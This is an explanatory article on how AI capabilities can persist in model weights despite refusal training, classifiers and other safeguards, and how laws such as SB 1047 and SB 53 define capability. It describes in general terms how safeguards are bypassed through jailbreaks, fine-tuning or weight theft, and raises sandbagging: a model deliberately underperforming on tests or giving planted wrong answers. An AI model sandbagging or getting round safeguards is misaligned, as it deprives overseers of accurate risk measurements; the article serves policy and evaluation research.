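# Regulating AI capabilities that are present in a model's weights but suppressed in its behavior

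## How a model can hold an ability it does not show

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text using patterns learned from a vast amount of writing. The companies that build these models do not want the public to have access to every ability a model has learned, because the same chemistry that helps a student can help someone trying to make a nerve agent. Before release, they train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters, or restrict who may use it, but the ability often remains in the model.

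This creates a problem for regulation because governments and companies increasingly tie duties such as testing, reporting and tighter security to what a model can do. A model that could explain a synthesis but declines to is capable in one sense but not in another. A latent capability is an ability that the model's internals support but that does not appear in ordinary use. Deployed behavior is what ordinary users get with all the protections in place. Much of the argument over regulating suppressed abilities is about whether rules should be based on latent capability, deployed behavior or something in between.

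### From training data to weights

Today's models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, which is set automatically during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the network processes an example, and where it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve the next attempt. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. To get better at predicting the next word of a chemistry paper, a network has to learn some chemistry.

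Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of models. Training also produces no list of what the model has learned, so a company can know that virology papers went into the training data without knowing exactly what its model can now do with them.

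Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but responds inconsistently to requests. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data. They show it examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind the raters prefer. Fine-tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant, and most developers also teach the model to refuse some requests at this stage.

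Fine-tuning usually does not remove a model's knowledge of chemistry, even though it adjusts the same weights that hold that knowledge. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such knowledge is hard to remove. A passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the head of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describes what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" over the underlying capabilities. After fine-tuning, the weights can still encode how two compounds react, even though the model now responds to a question about them with an apology instead of an answer.

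### Where developers suppress an ability

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from using or revealing a capability. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, and others are in the product built around it. People rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing.

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard built into a model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests, often including ones that testers have disguised. Its weakness is the jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards. Someone might write the request in Morse code, use a language that was scarce in the training data, or break a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues describe a game of "cat and mouse" in which developers train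 against the jailbreaks they know of and other people find new ones.

Unlearning is meant to target the knowledge itself. The developer trains the finished model with an algorithm designed to suppress a particular subject, so that the model answers questions about it poorly instead of refusing them. The model then appears ignorant, but experiments are needed to determine whether current methods erase the knowledge or only hide it.

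Classifiers are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and can block a request or send it elsewhere, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an unusually clear example. The two products, announced in June 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5 was for general use, and classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice of the switch. Anthropic's programming interface blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason. Fable 5's public answers on those subjects were about as good as Opus 4.8's, even though its weights were those of the most capable model the company had trained.

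Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of vetted partners. This is suppression by limiting access. The ability works fully, and the developer controls who can use it by checking identities, releasing the model in stages, or keeping it in-house.

Data filtering differs from all of these because it acts before there is anything to suppress. The developer removes hazardous material from the training data, and if the filter works, the ability may never form. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, screened documents with a list of keywords and passed the suspicious ones to a classifier. But filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful depends on context. Casper and colleagues leave open whether unsafe abilities could emerge from data that a filter had judged benign. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a model with no stored knowledge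 of a subject can still use hazardous information from the prompt or a search tool.

### Who can undo what

A safeguard's value depends on who is trying to get around it and what access they have. Most people use a model through an app or a programming interface and can only send it text. Some business customers can also fine-tune it by sending training examples to the developer, who runs the training and keeps the weights. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has much the same access as someone who downloaded an open one.

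| Safeguard | User with a prompt | Customer with fine-tuning access | Anyone holding the weights, downloaded or stolen | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Sometimes, with a jailbreak | Often, with a small set of examples | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, and may keep a version without it |
| Unlearning | Occasionally | Possibly, by retraining on the subject | Often, by retraining on the subject | Yes, from an earlier copy of the weights |
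| Classifiers | Sometimes, by disguising the request | Not by fine-tuning alone | Yes, by not running them | Yes, for any customer it chooses |
| Access limits | Only by passing or deceiving the vetting | Only by passing or deceiving the vetting | Nothing left to undo | Yes |
| Data filtering | No, but can supply the missing material | Only by teaching the subject | Only by teaching the subject | By teaching the subject or training again |

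Customers with fine-tuning access can remove a closed model's protections, a risk that is easy to overlook. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews work in which researchers did this through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally by training it on harmless data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) connects this effect to the brittleness of the original safety training. A developer can at least monitor what customers upload and close an account.

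Developers lose that option when they release a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters and fine-tune away its refusals on a private machine. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. This is why data filtering attracts so much interest for open releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Someone with enough data and computing power can still teach a model what its developer left out.

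Theft matters because it turns a closed model into an uncontrolled one without anyone deciding to release it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centers could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological abilities of its model Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights.

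The developer can reach a model's suppressed abilities more easily than anyone else. For testing, companies often produce a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, explains that standard safety training masks abilities that even people with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning, so testing the public version would understate the danger. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still tended to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though the company judged that this did not significantly change its conclusions.

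### Elicitation

Elicitation is any effort to make a model show its abilities. It includes removing refusals, but much of it has nothing to do with safeguards. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticize one another. The institute says such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computation would. Fine-tuning the model on the subject being tested improves performance further.

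Elicitation effort is the data, computing power, skill and access that someone uses to draw out a model's hidden abilities. Testing with too little effort is called under-elicitation, and its results reflect the testers' limits more than the model's. How much effort is enough depends on which adversaries are of concern. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. A lone amateur with a list of published jailbreaks and a state laboratory with stolen weights would get different results from the same model. Elicitation techniques also improve after a model's release, so test results go out of date.

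### Thresholds and what they could measure

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a law or a company policy requires stronger measures. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties such thresholds to safeguards. It commits the company to add specified protections before going further if testing finds that a model has the ability. Twelve companies published or revised such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of the practice into law.

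The "if" in such a commitment must refer to something measurable. There are four main candidates, and a simple example shows how they differ. Suppose a company trains a medium-sized model on a broad collection of text that includes plenty of chemistry, then fine-tunes the model to decline every chemistry question.

A rule could count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule that applies above a stated count is a compute threshold. Such a rule is easy to apply because the developer can estimate the count before training starts. But the count is the same whether the training data consisted of chemistry journals or cookbooks. The rule would cover this model only if its count were above the threshold, whether or not the model refuses requests.

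A rule could instead be based on what the weights contain. By that standard the model has the capability, because its weights encode the chemistry. This is hard to prove, because methods for reading knowledge directly out of a network lag well behind the growth in what networks can do. The usual evidence that a model contains an ability is therefore that somebody has got the model to show it.

A rule could measure what people can elicit from a model with a stated amount of effort. The result depends on that effort. If testers only ask plain questions, the model refuses and passes. An afternoon of jailbreak attempts might produce some useful fragments. Someone with the weights, a set of worked chemistry answers and a modest computing budget might recover nearly all of the suppressed ability. Such a rule is incomplete unless it specifies which of these levels of effort it covers.

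A rule based on deployed behavior would be the most lenient. Ordinary users get no chemistry help from this model, so the rule would leave it unregulated, at least until a working jailbreak becomes widely known.

Now suppose the company trains a second model of the same size with the same amount of compute, but filters the chemistry out of the training data and replaces it with other text. The original refuses chemistry questions that it has the knowledge to answer, while the second model lacks that knowledge. A rule based on compute or deployed behavior would treat the two alike, because they used the same compute and neither helps an ordinary user with chemistry. Yet if the company published both sets of weights, anyone could turn the original into a chemistry assistant with a little fine-tuning, but would have to teach the second model the subject from the beginning.

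With enough textbooks and computing time, somebody could train the twin to answer too. It would then be odd to say that the knowledge of chemistry had been in its weights all along. Anyone who defines capability in terms of effort therefore has to decide where drawing out an ability ends and teaching it begins.

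## Theory: what it takes for a model to have a capability

Philosophers have long argued about what it means to say that someone can do something. A pianist on a plane can play the piano in one sense but not in another. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, bring that debate to language models. On their account, a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed were it trying.

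### Success, given an attempt

The definition includes the condition about trying because simpler definitions give wrong results. A single success or failure proves little about what a model can do. A program that picks words at random will sometimes print the correct answer to a sum, and a model may fail a plain question but pass, with the same weights, once the prompt tells it to work step by step. Harding and Sharadin think most researchers therefore use a looser rule, under which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds in some set of conditions.

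They object that a model can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to print 57 whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added anything. Similarly, GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on it was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for it is that it was aimed at that task. "Trying" in this sense implies no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking for an attempt by changing the input. If a model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, while rewording the question should not. The model that prints 57 on instruction fails this check, because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. An attempt can pass the check and still be wrong. Evaluators would pose many questions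 under several conditions, discard the outputs that are not attempts, and see how often the rest succeed. If they have to discard nearly everything, they should be wary of the result.

This account handles ordinary refusals well. A model trained to decline chemistry questions gives much the same apology whichever compound the question names, so the apology is not an attempt to answer and does not count as a failure. The relevant evidence is the quality of the answers the model gives when jailbroken. Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning on human ratings makes the model try less often but mostly doesn't change whether it succeeds when it tries. Similarly, they hold that a perfect outside filter would remove the ability from the deployed system but not from the model inside it.

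A model that never attempts a task, however it is prompted, is a harder case. Evaluators have nothing to score, and Harding and Sharadin accept that most people would say the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, they borrow a requirement from the philosophical literature that some action "practically available" to the model would lead to success. For a language model, that means an output it has a reasonable probability of producing. A model that always refuses has no such output, so under this requirement it lacks the ability.

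The repaired definition fits intuition but would make a poor legal test for open-weight models. It covers only the model as it stands, and Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model. A law based on it would clear a model whose refusals never fail at release, even if anyone who downloaded the weights could remove those refusals the same day.

Training a model to answer wrongly can also mislead evaluators. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to name a plausible but incorrect ingredient whenever someone asks about a synthesis. Its answer depends on the compound but not on how the question is worded, so it passes the check for whether the model attempted the task. Evaluators would record repeated failed attempts and conclude that the model cannot do chemistry.

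The definition handles these outputs better than the check does, because they may be better explained as aimed at a wrong answer than as aimed at the right one. A multiple-choice test could show this. On a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, guessing would get about 25 right. A model that encodes the answers to 90 of them, avoids those answers and guesses on the other ten would get two or three. A model without information about which answers are right would almost never score that low. But if a developer trained the model to score 25, its score would no longer reveal that information, and evaluators would have to examine or change the weights.

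### Capability relative to effort

Harding and Sharadin mention in a footnote that the computing budget needed to fine-tune an ability into view might be a natural measure of how hard the ability is to elicit. That idea can be turned into a definition. Let *C(M, T, e)* be the best score that model *M* reaches on task *T* by any prompting, tools or fine-tuning that costs at most *e*. In symbols:

*C(M, T, e)* = the maximum of score(*p(M)*, *T*) over all procedures *p* with cost(*p*) ≤ *e*

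Here *p* is one way of eliciting the ability, such as a jailbreak or a round of fine-tuning, and *p(M)* is the model after that treatment. Raising the budget can never lower *C*, because nobody has to spend the extra money. The definition treats the model that refuses and the model that answers wrongly alike, because it considers only the cost of getting correct answers from them. Saying that a model "has" a capability then means that it can reach a given score with a given amount of effort.

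*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning, uses a related definition of capability: a model's probability of solving a task within a computing budget. It separates tasks that are practically impossible for the model from those it solves reliably, so that lucky guesses do not count as ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability purely by behavior, as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test questions. This guards against reading too much into one failed question, but it leaves less room for suppressed abilities, because a model that refuses every time also has a stable pattern.

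In practice, specifying *e* requires a budget, a kind of access and a date. A single budget figure can cover computing time, training data and skilled staff, because money buys all three. The kind of access has to be specified separately because an app user cannot buy access to the weights. The date matters because elicitation techniques improve.

If the effort *e* is unlimited, nearly every large model "has" nearly every capability that anyone knows how to teach, so a rule based on the definition could not be used to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. With enough data and computing power, fine-tuning can overwrite every weight in the network, which amounts to training a new model. Harding and Sharadin see only a difference of degree between fine-tuning a model and training a new one. A network of the same size that started with random weights would end up with much the same score.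 Prompting raises a similar problem, because someone could paste a complete set of instructions into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them.

### Eliciting and teaching

A control model *N* can separate what a procedure teaches *M* from what was already in *M*'s weights. *N* must match *M* except that its training data leaves out the subject being tested, such as chemistry. When both models undergo the same procedure, *N*'s improvement is an estimate of how much the procedure taught, and any further improvement in *M* points to something already in its weights.

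The numbers in this table are invented. *M* is again the model that refuses chemistry questions, and *N* is its twin. Each score is the number of correct answers to 100 short factual questions. The 300 worked answers concern different compounds from those in the test, while the textbooks and the wider literature also cover the tested facts.

| Elicitation effort (invented figures) | *C* for *M*, which refuses | *C* for *N*, which never learned | Difference |
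|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, $0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Published jailbreaks, $100 | 31 | 4 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 worked answers, $1,000 | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| Fine-tuning on a shelf of textbooks, $50,000 | 84 | 46 | 38 |
| Long retraining on the chemistry literature, $2 million | 88 | 87 | 1 |

Asking plain questions does not distinguish the two models. With $1,000 of spending on each, *M* improves by 76 points and *N* by 6, so on the simplest accounting the procedure taught *M* 6 points' worth of chemistry and elicited the other 70. With $2 million, both models do well, and *M*'s score is no longer evidence that it knew any chemistry beforehand. The table also shows that reaching a score of 75 costs at most $1,000 with *M* and more than $50,000 with *N*. Which row should matter to a regulator is a policy choice.

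The subtraction assumes that both models learn equally fast from the same material, which is doubtful. A model that already encodes some chemistry can probably learn more from each new example, so part of the 70 points may be new learning that depended on what the model already encoded. Testing on facts that the fine-tuning examples never mention helps separate the two. If *M* gives the melting point of a compound that appears in none of the examples, and the figure can't be worked out from them, it must have come from *M*'s weights. Skills are harder to separate than facts, because 300 worked plans for different syntheses can teach a general method of planning.

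Good controls are also scarce. To make one, a developer would have to pay for a second round of pre-training, and removing chemistry from the data also removes some related biology and physics, so the control may be weaker in other subjects too. Data filtering of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used produces suitable pairs of models for research, and experimenters who deliberately suppress an ability know what the model could do beforehand. For most commercial models, investigators would have to use an older or smaller model that is poor at the subject, which would give a rougher estimate.

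### Knowledge that does not reach the output

So far, evidence that an ability is in the weights has come from getting the model to show it. In a stricter sense, knowledge is latent when a network encodes facts that its answers do not express, even when no safeguard blocks them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defined this precisely enough to measure it.

The measurement starts with a question and a list of plausible answers, some right and some wrong. A scoring method uses information from the model to give each answer a number. Knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher number. With two right answers and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs, and a method that orders six of them correctly gives *K* = 0.75. A *K* of 1 means perfect knowledge by that method.

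The researchers measured expressed and internal knowledge with the same formula but scored answers differently. For expressed knowledge, they used three scores based on the probabilities the model assigns to words: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For internal knowledge, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside one of the network's layers as the model processes the question and answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. They trained the probe on facts other than the ones tested. Otherwise, the knowledge might have been in the probe rather than in the model, which is the problem of teaching again.

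The study tested three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers to every question, another language model graded them, and the researchers added the correct answer when it was missing. The probe beat every expressed score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than expressed knowledge, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

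One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 tries. The probe ranked both acceptable answers above all four wrong ones. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

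Nobody had suppressed these facts, so the result shows that a model can encode more than it expresses even without a relevant safeguard. A difference between weights and behavior is therefore not in itself a sign that a developer hid something. The gap was also hard to exploit. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 generated answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been on the list. A probe can recognize a correct answer that somebody supplies, but writing out a working synthesis requires much more. The experiment also used small models and single facts, and it did not test whether a model that ranked one fact correctly also encoded related facts.

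A regulator might want to use a probe as legal evidence that a model contains hazardous knowledge. A positive result would be some evidence of this if the same probing method found nothing in a control model. Finding nothing would be very weak evidence that the knowledge is absent, because Gekhman and colleagues tried only one simple kind of probe out of a vast number of possible ones. And under a law concerned with practical help to weapon makers, the regulator would have to prove more than the model's ability to rank answers.

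The leading research teams are not working toward a full inventory of what a model contains. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring a model's internal activity and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

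The tools are improving, but their results still need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to turn a model's internal activity into text, partly because the results of earlier tools aren't self-explanatory. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a network's middle layers, but had to filter out spurious readings to do it. A court would want to know how often such a tool finds knowledge that the model doesn't have, which would have to be measured on models whose contents are already known.

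For now, an internal reading is better suited to guiding an investigation than to settling a case. Testers could use it to decide where to look harder, or to support a finding they have also reached by elicitation. Lindsey also describes a forensic use, in which investigators try to establish why a model acted as it did in a particular incident. Demand for this is likely to grow, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning leaves more out.

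### What a failed test can prove

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish lower bounds on what a model can do but cannot establish upper bounds. This follows from the definition of *C* as the best result over every procedure within the budget. Testers try only some of those procedures, so their best score cannot be higher than *C* but can be much lower. When a model fails a task, a better prompt or another round of fine-tuning might have worked.

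A benchmark result can reflect only a small part of a model's ability. In a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the program and tools around it, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

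A model's failure on a test can still be useful evidence about misuse, because misuse depends only on the abilities that people can actually elicit. Testers need good reason to think that *C* is low at the level of effort likely attackers can manage, but they don't need to know the most a model could ever do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this inference. Testers must have thought of every route to harm that the attackers would find, and their elicitation must be at least as good as the attackers'. They must also have chosen good proxy tasks. Testers don't ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they use safer substitutes, and failure on a substitute is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the same skill. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts.

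The last assumption is plausible for amateurs, because testers can have helpful-only models and fine-tuning access while the public can only send prompts. It is much less plausible for a well-funded state, and the testers' advantage largely disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model produces a usable answer once in every 100 tries on average. Testers who try 50 times have about a 60% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one. If the attacker can tell which answer works, a success rate that testers might dismiss as luck is enough. A standard of reliability that suits a coding assistant may therefore be too strict for judging whether a model has a dangerous ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that, for some harmful abilities, a single situation in which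 the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

These arguments apply to people misusing a model, but not to an AI system that causes harm on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a system might use abilities that testers had failed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on the test.

### Helpful-only models and task-specific fine-tuning

Testers who want a result close to *C* mostly choose between prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model for the task. Prompting takes less work, because the developer can use one helpful-only model for tests in every subject. There is also little risk of teaching the model the answers, as long as the prompts do not contain them. However, helpful-only training removes a general habit of refusing and may leave narrower problems in place. Anthropic's helpful-only Mythos 5, for example, still held back on some biology tasks. A model trained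 to give wrong answers about one family of compounds might also keep giving them, since the helpful-only training may never have covered that subject.

Fine-tuning on the task targets such problems directly, because training corrects the model's wrong answers. A simple habit may take few examples to remove. But the training questions have to be similar enough to the test questions to trigger the same habit. If a model underperforms on one type of question and the training set omits that type, the problem can persist.

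The method also depends on having good answers to train on. If a model could outdo the experts who wrote the examples, training it to imitate them may lower its score. Barnett and Thiergart make a related point about new kinds of security flaw, for which no examples exist. Testers can instead reward the model for results, which doesn't require example answers, but rewards can only strengthen an approach that the model already takes at least occasionally.

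Fine-tuning is also the elicitation method most likely to teach a model an ability it lacked. A high score after 300 examples suggests that the model already had the ability if a control model trained on the same examples stays near zero, but if the control does nearly as well, the training probably taught it. If a model still fails after competent fine-tuning on good examples, that is stronger evidence that the ability is missing than any number of failed prompts, though the result still depends on the testers' methods and budget.

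## Legal texts: how laws and orders define capability

Most rules on dangerous AI use one test to decide which models or companies they cover and another to decide what a covered company must look for and how it must respond. Drafters have usually based coverage on training compute, because it is easy to count, and dealt with capability in the duties. The wording of those duties matters most for suppressed abilities, because a law can cover a company based on its model's training compute without requiring it to find out what the model could do without its refusals.

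### A model that someone could easily modify

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model". The *Glossary* for a report on open-weight models by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reproduces the definition. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) and be useful in many contexts. It also had to be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

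The order's definition also covered models provided to users with technical safeguards meant to keep them from the unsafe capabilities, so coverage did not depend on a model's behavior as deployed. The phrase "easily modified" suggests that coverage depended instead on what people could elicit with a certain amount of effort, but the order specified that amount only with the word "easily".

The invented chemistry example from the previous section shows how much depended on the word "easily." Fine-tuning for $1,000 restored most of the refusing model's answers, and most people would call that easy. Its twin, which had never learned chemistry, answered nearly half the questions after $50,000 of fine-tuning. Whether that is easy depends on who is doing it, a student or a government, and the order didn't specify. The order would also cover a model that had unlearned chemistry if a little retraining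 brought the knowledge back. But if recovering it cost as much as teaching the subject from the beginning, the developer would have a good argument that the order didn't cover the model.

NTIA gave a practical reason for ignoring safeguards in open-weight models: people can remove superficial ones and then run the model with more permissions than its developer intended. But the capability definition was barely tested. The order's reporting duties used an interim compute threshold, and President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

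### From hazardous capability to critical harm

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, began with an even broader idea of capability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March 2024 version. If a model met that version's compute test, its treatment depended on whether it had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to enable a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, or a comparable harm. The definition also included damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person.

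The definition expressly included abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning and other modifications by "third-party experts". This allowed for far more effort than the phrase "easily modified" implies. The definition set no limit on the experts' money, data or time, so it did not distinguish between eliciting an ability the model already had and teaching it a new one.

Another part of the definition partly supplied the missing limit by counting a harm only if people would find it much harder to bring about without a covered model. This is a test of marginal uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. Suppose experts would have to spend $2 million teaching chemistry to a covered model. If they could teach a smaller, uncovered model for about the same amount, the covered model would not make the harm much easier to cause, and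 the capability arguably would not count. The uplift condition therefore works somewhat like a control model in an experiment, helping to separate what the model contributes from what the experts add. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that the drafters intended it for this purpose.

The duty attached to the definition was the harder problem. The bill required a developer to decide, before training began, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The developer had to certify the decision under penalty of perjury. Barnett and Thiergart point out that tests cannot establish upper bounds, and before training there is no model to test, so the certificate would have rested on forecasts from similar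 models. The bill did protect developers who made an honest mistake, reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but only with security measures, a way to shut it down, and a written testing protocol. It could not release the model while there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use the hazardous capability to cause a critical harm. Safeguards therefore strongly affected whether the developer could release the model, although they did not change whether the model had the capability.

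Over the following months, amendments moved the bill away from capability. An April version renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept its substance (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In June an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption. The revised bill required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm", add reasonable safeguards, and hold back any model that still posed an unreasonable risk (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

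The June text still covered removing safeguards, but now in its definition of a "post-training modification". The term meant any change to a model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, combining it with other software, or "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". A copy changed in these ways was a "covered model derivative", and developers had to take derivatives into account in their risk assessments. If a company published a model's weights and a stranger trained away the refusals, the stranger's copy was still a derivative of the company's model. However, someone who fine-tuned a model with more than a set amount of computing was legally the developer of a new model.

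The change from capability to harm matters when two companies hold identical weights, but one publishes them and the other keeps them on secure servers behind classifiers. Under the March definition, both models have the hazardous capability. Under the June definition, the second company could argue that its model poses no unreasonable risk, because an attacker would first have to steal the weights or get past the classifiers. This distinction is sensible if the security and classifiers are good, but it requires regulators to judge the safeguards as well as the model.

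The bill that reached the governor in September 2024 went further in the same direction. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* summarizes its central duty as reasonable care, a standard from negligence law. The final text counted only harms that a model caused or materially enabled, but still required developers to explain how their testing addressed post-training modifications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court interpreted these definitions.

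### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and in 2025 he signed a much narrower bill by the same senator, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. The law covers developers based on the compute used to train their models, and it places the fullest duties only on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

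The central provision is *California § 22757.12* (2025), cited here from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches a list of subjects. One is defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. The provision sets no minimum level of danger for the thresholds and does not require the developer to test a helpful-only version of the model, fine-tune it, or elicit its abilities in any other way. A company that asked its public chatbot some plain questions, and described that method accurately, could fairly argue that it had complied.

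A few parts of the law discourage such weak testing. The framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and it must cover the use of outside assessors. If a company publishes a commitment to test without safeguards, it must keep that commitment and may not make materially false statements about doing so, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Elicitation is therefore a legal duty in California only for companies that have publicly committed to it.

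Two of the statute's definitions bear on whether safeguards count. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. A stored model has no ordinary users and becomes dangerous if somebody steals it or it acts without permission, so a company cannot assess that risk from deployed behavior alone. The definition of "deploy" also includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the risk from deployment includes what people could do with published weights. Neither definition specifies how much effort to assume someone would put into bringing out a suppressed capability.

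The law makes an exception for information that is already publicly available in substantially the same form from a source other than a foundation model. In effect, this is a marginal-uplift test that leaves other AI models out of the comparison. A developer can invoke the exception by pointing to a textbook that contains the same passage on nerve agents, but not merely by pointing to a rival's open-weight model that gives the same advice.

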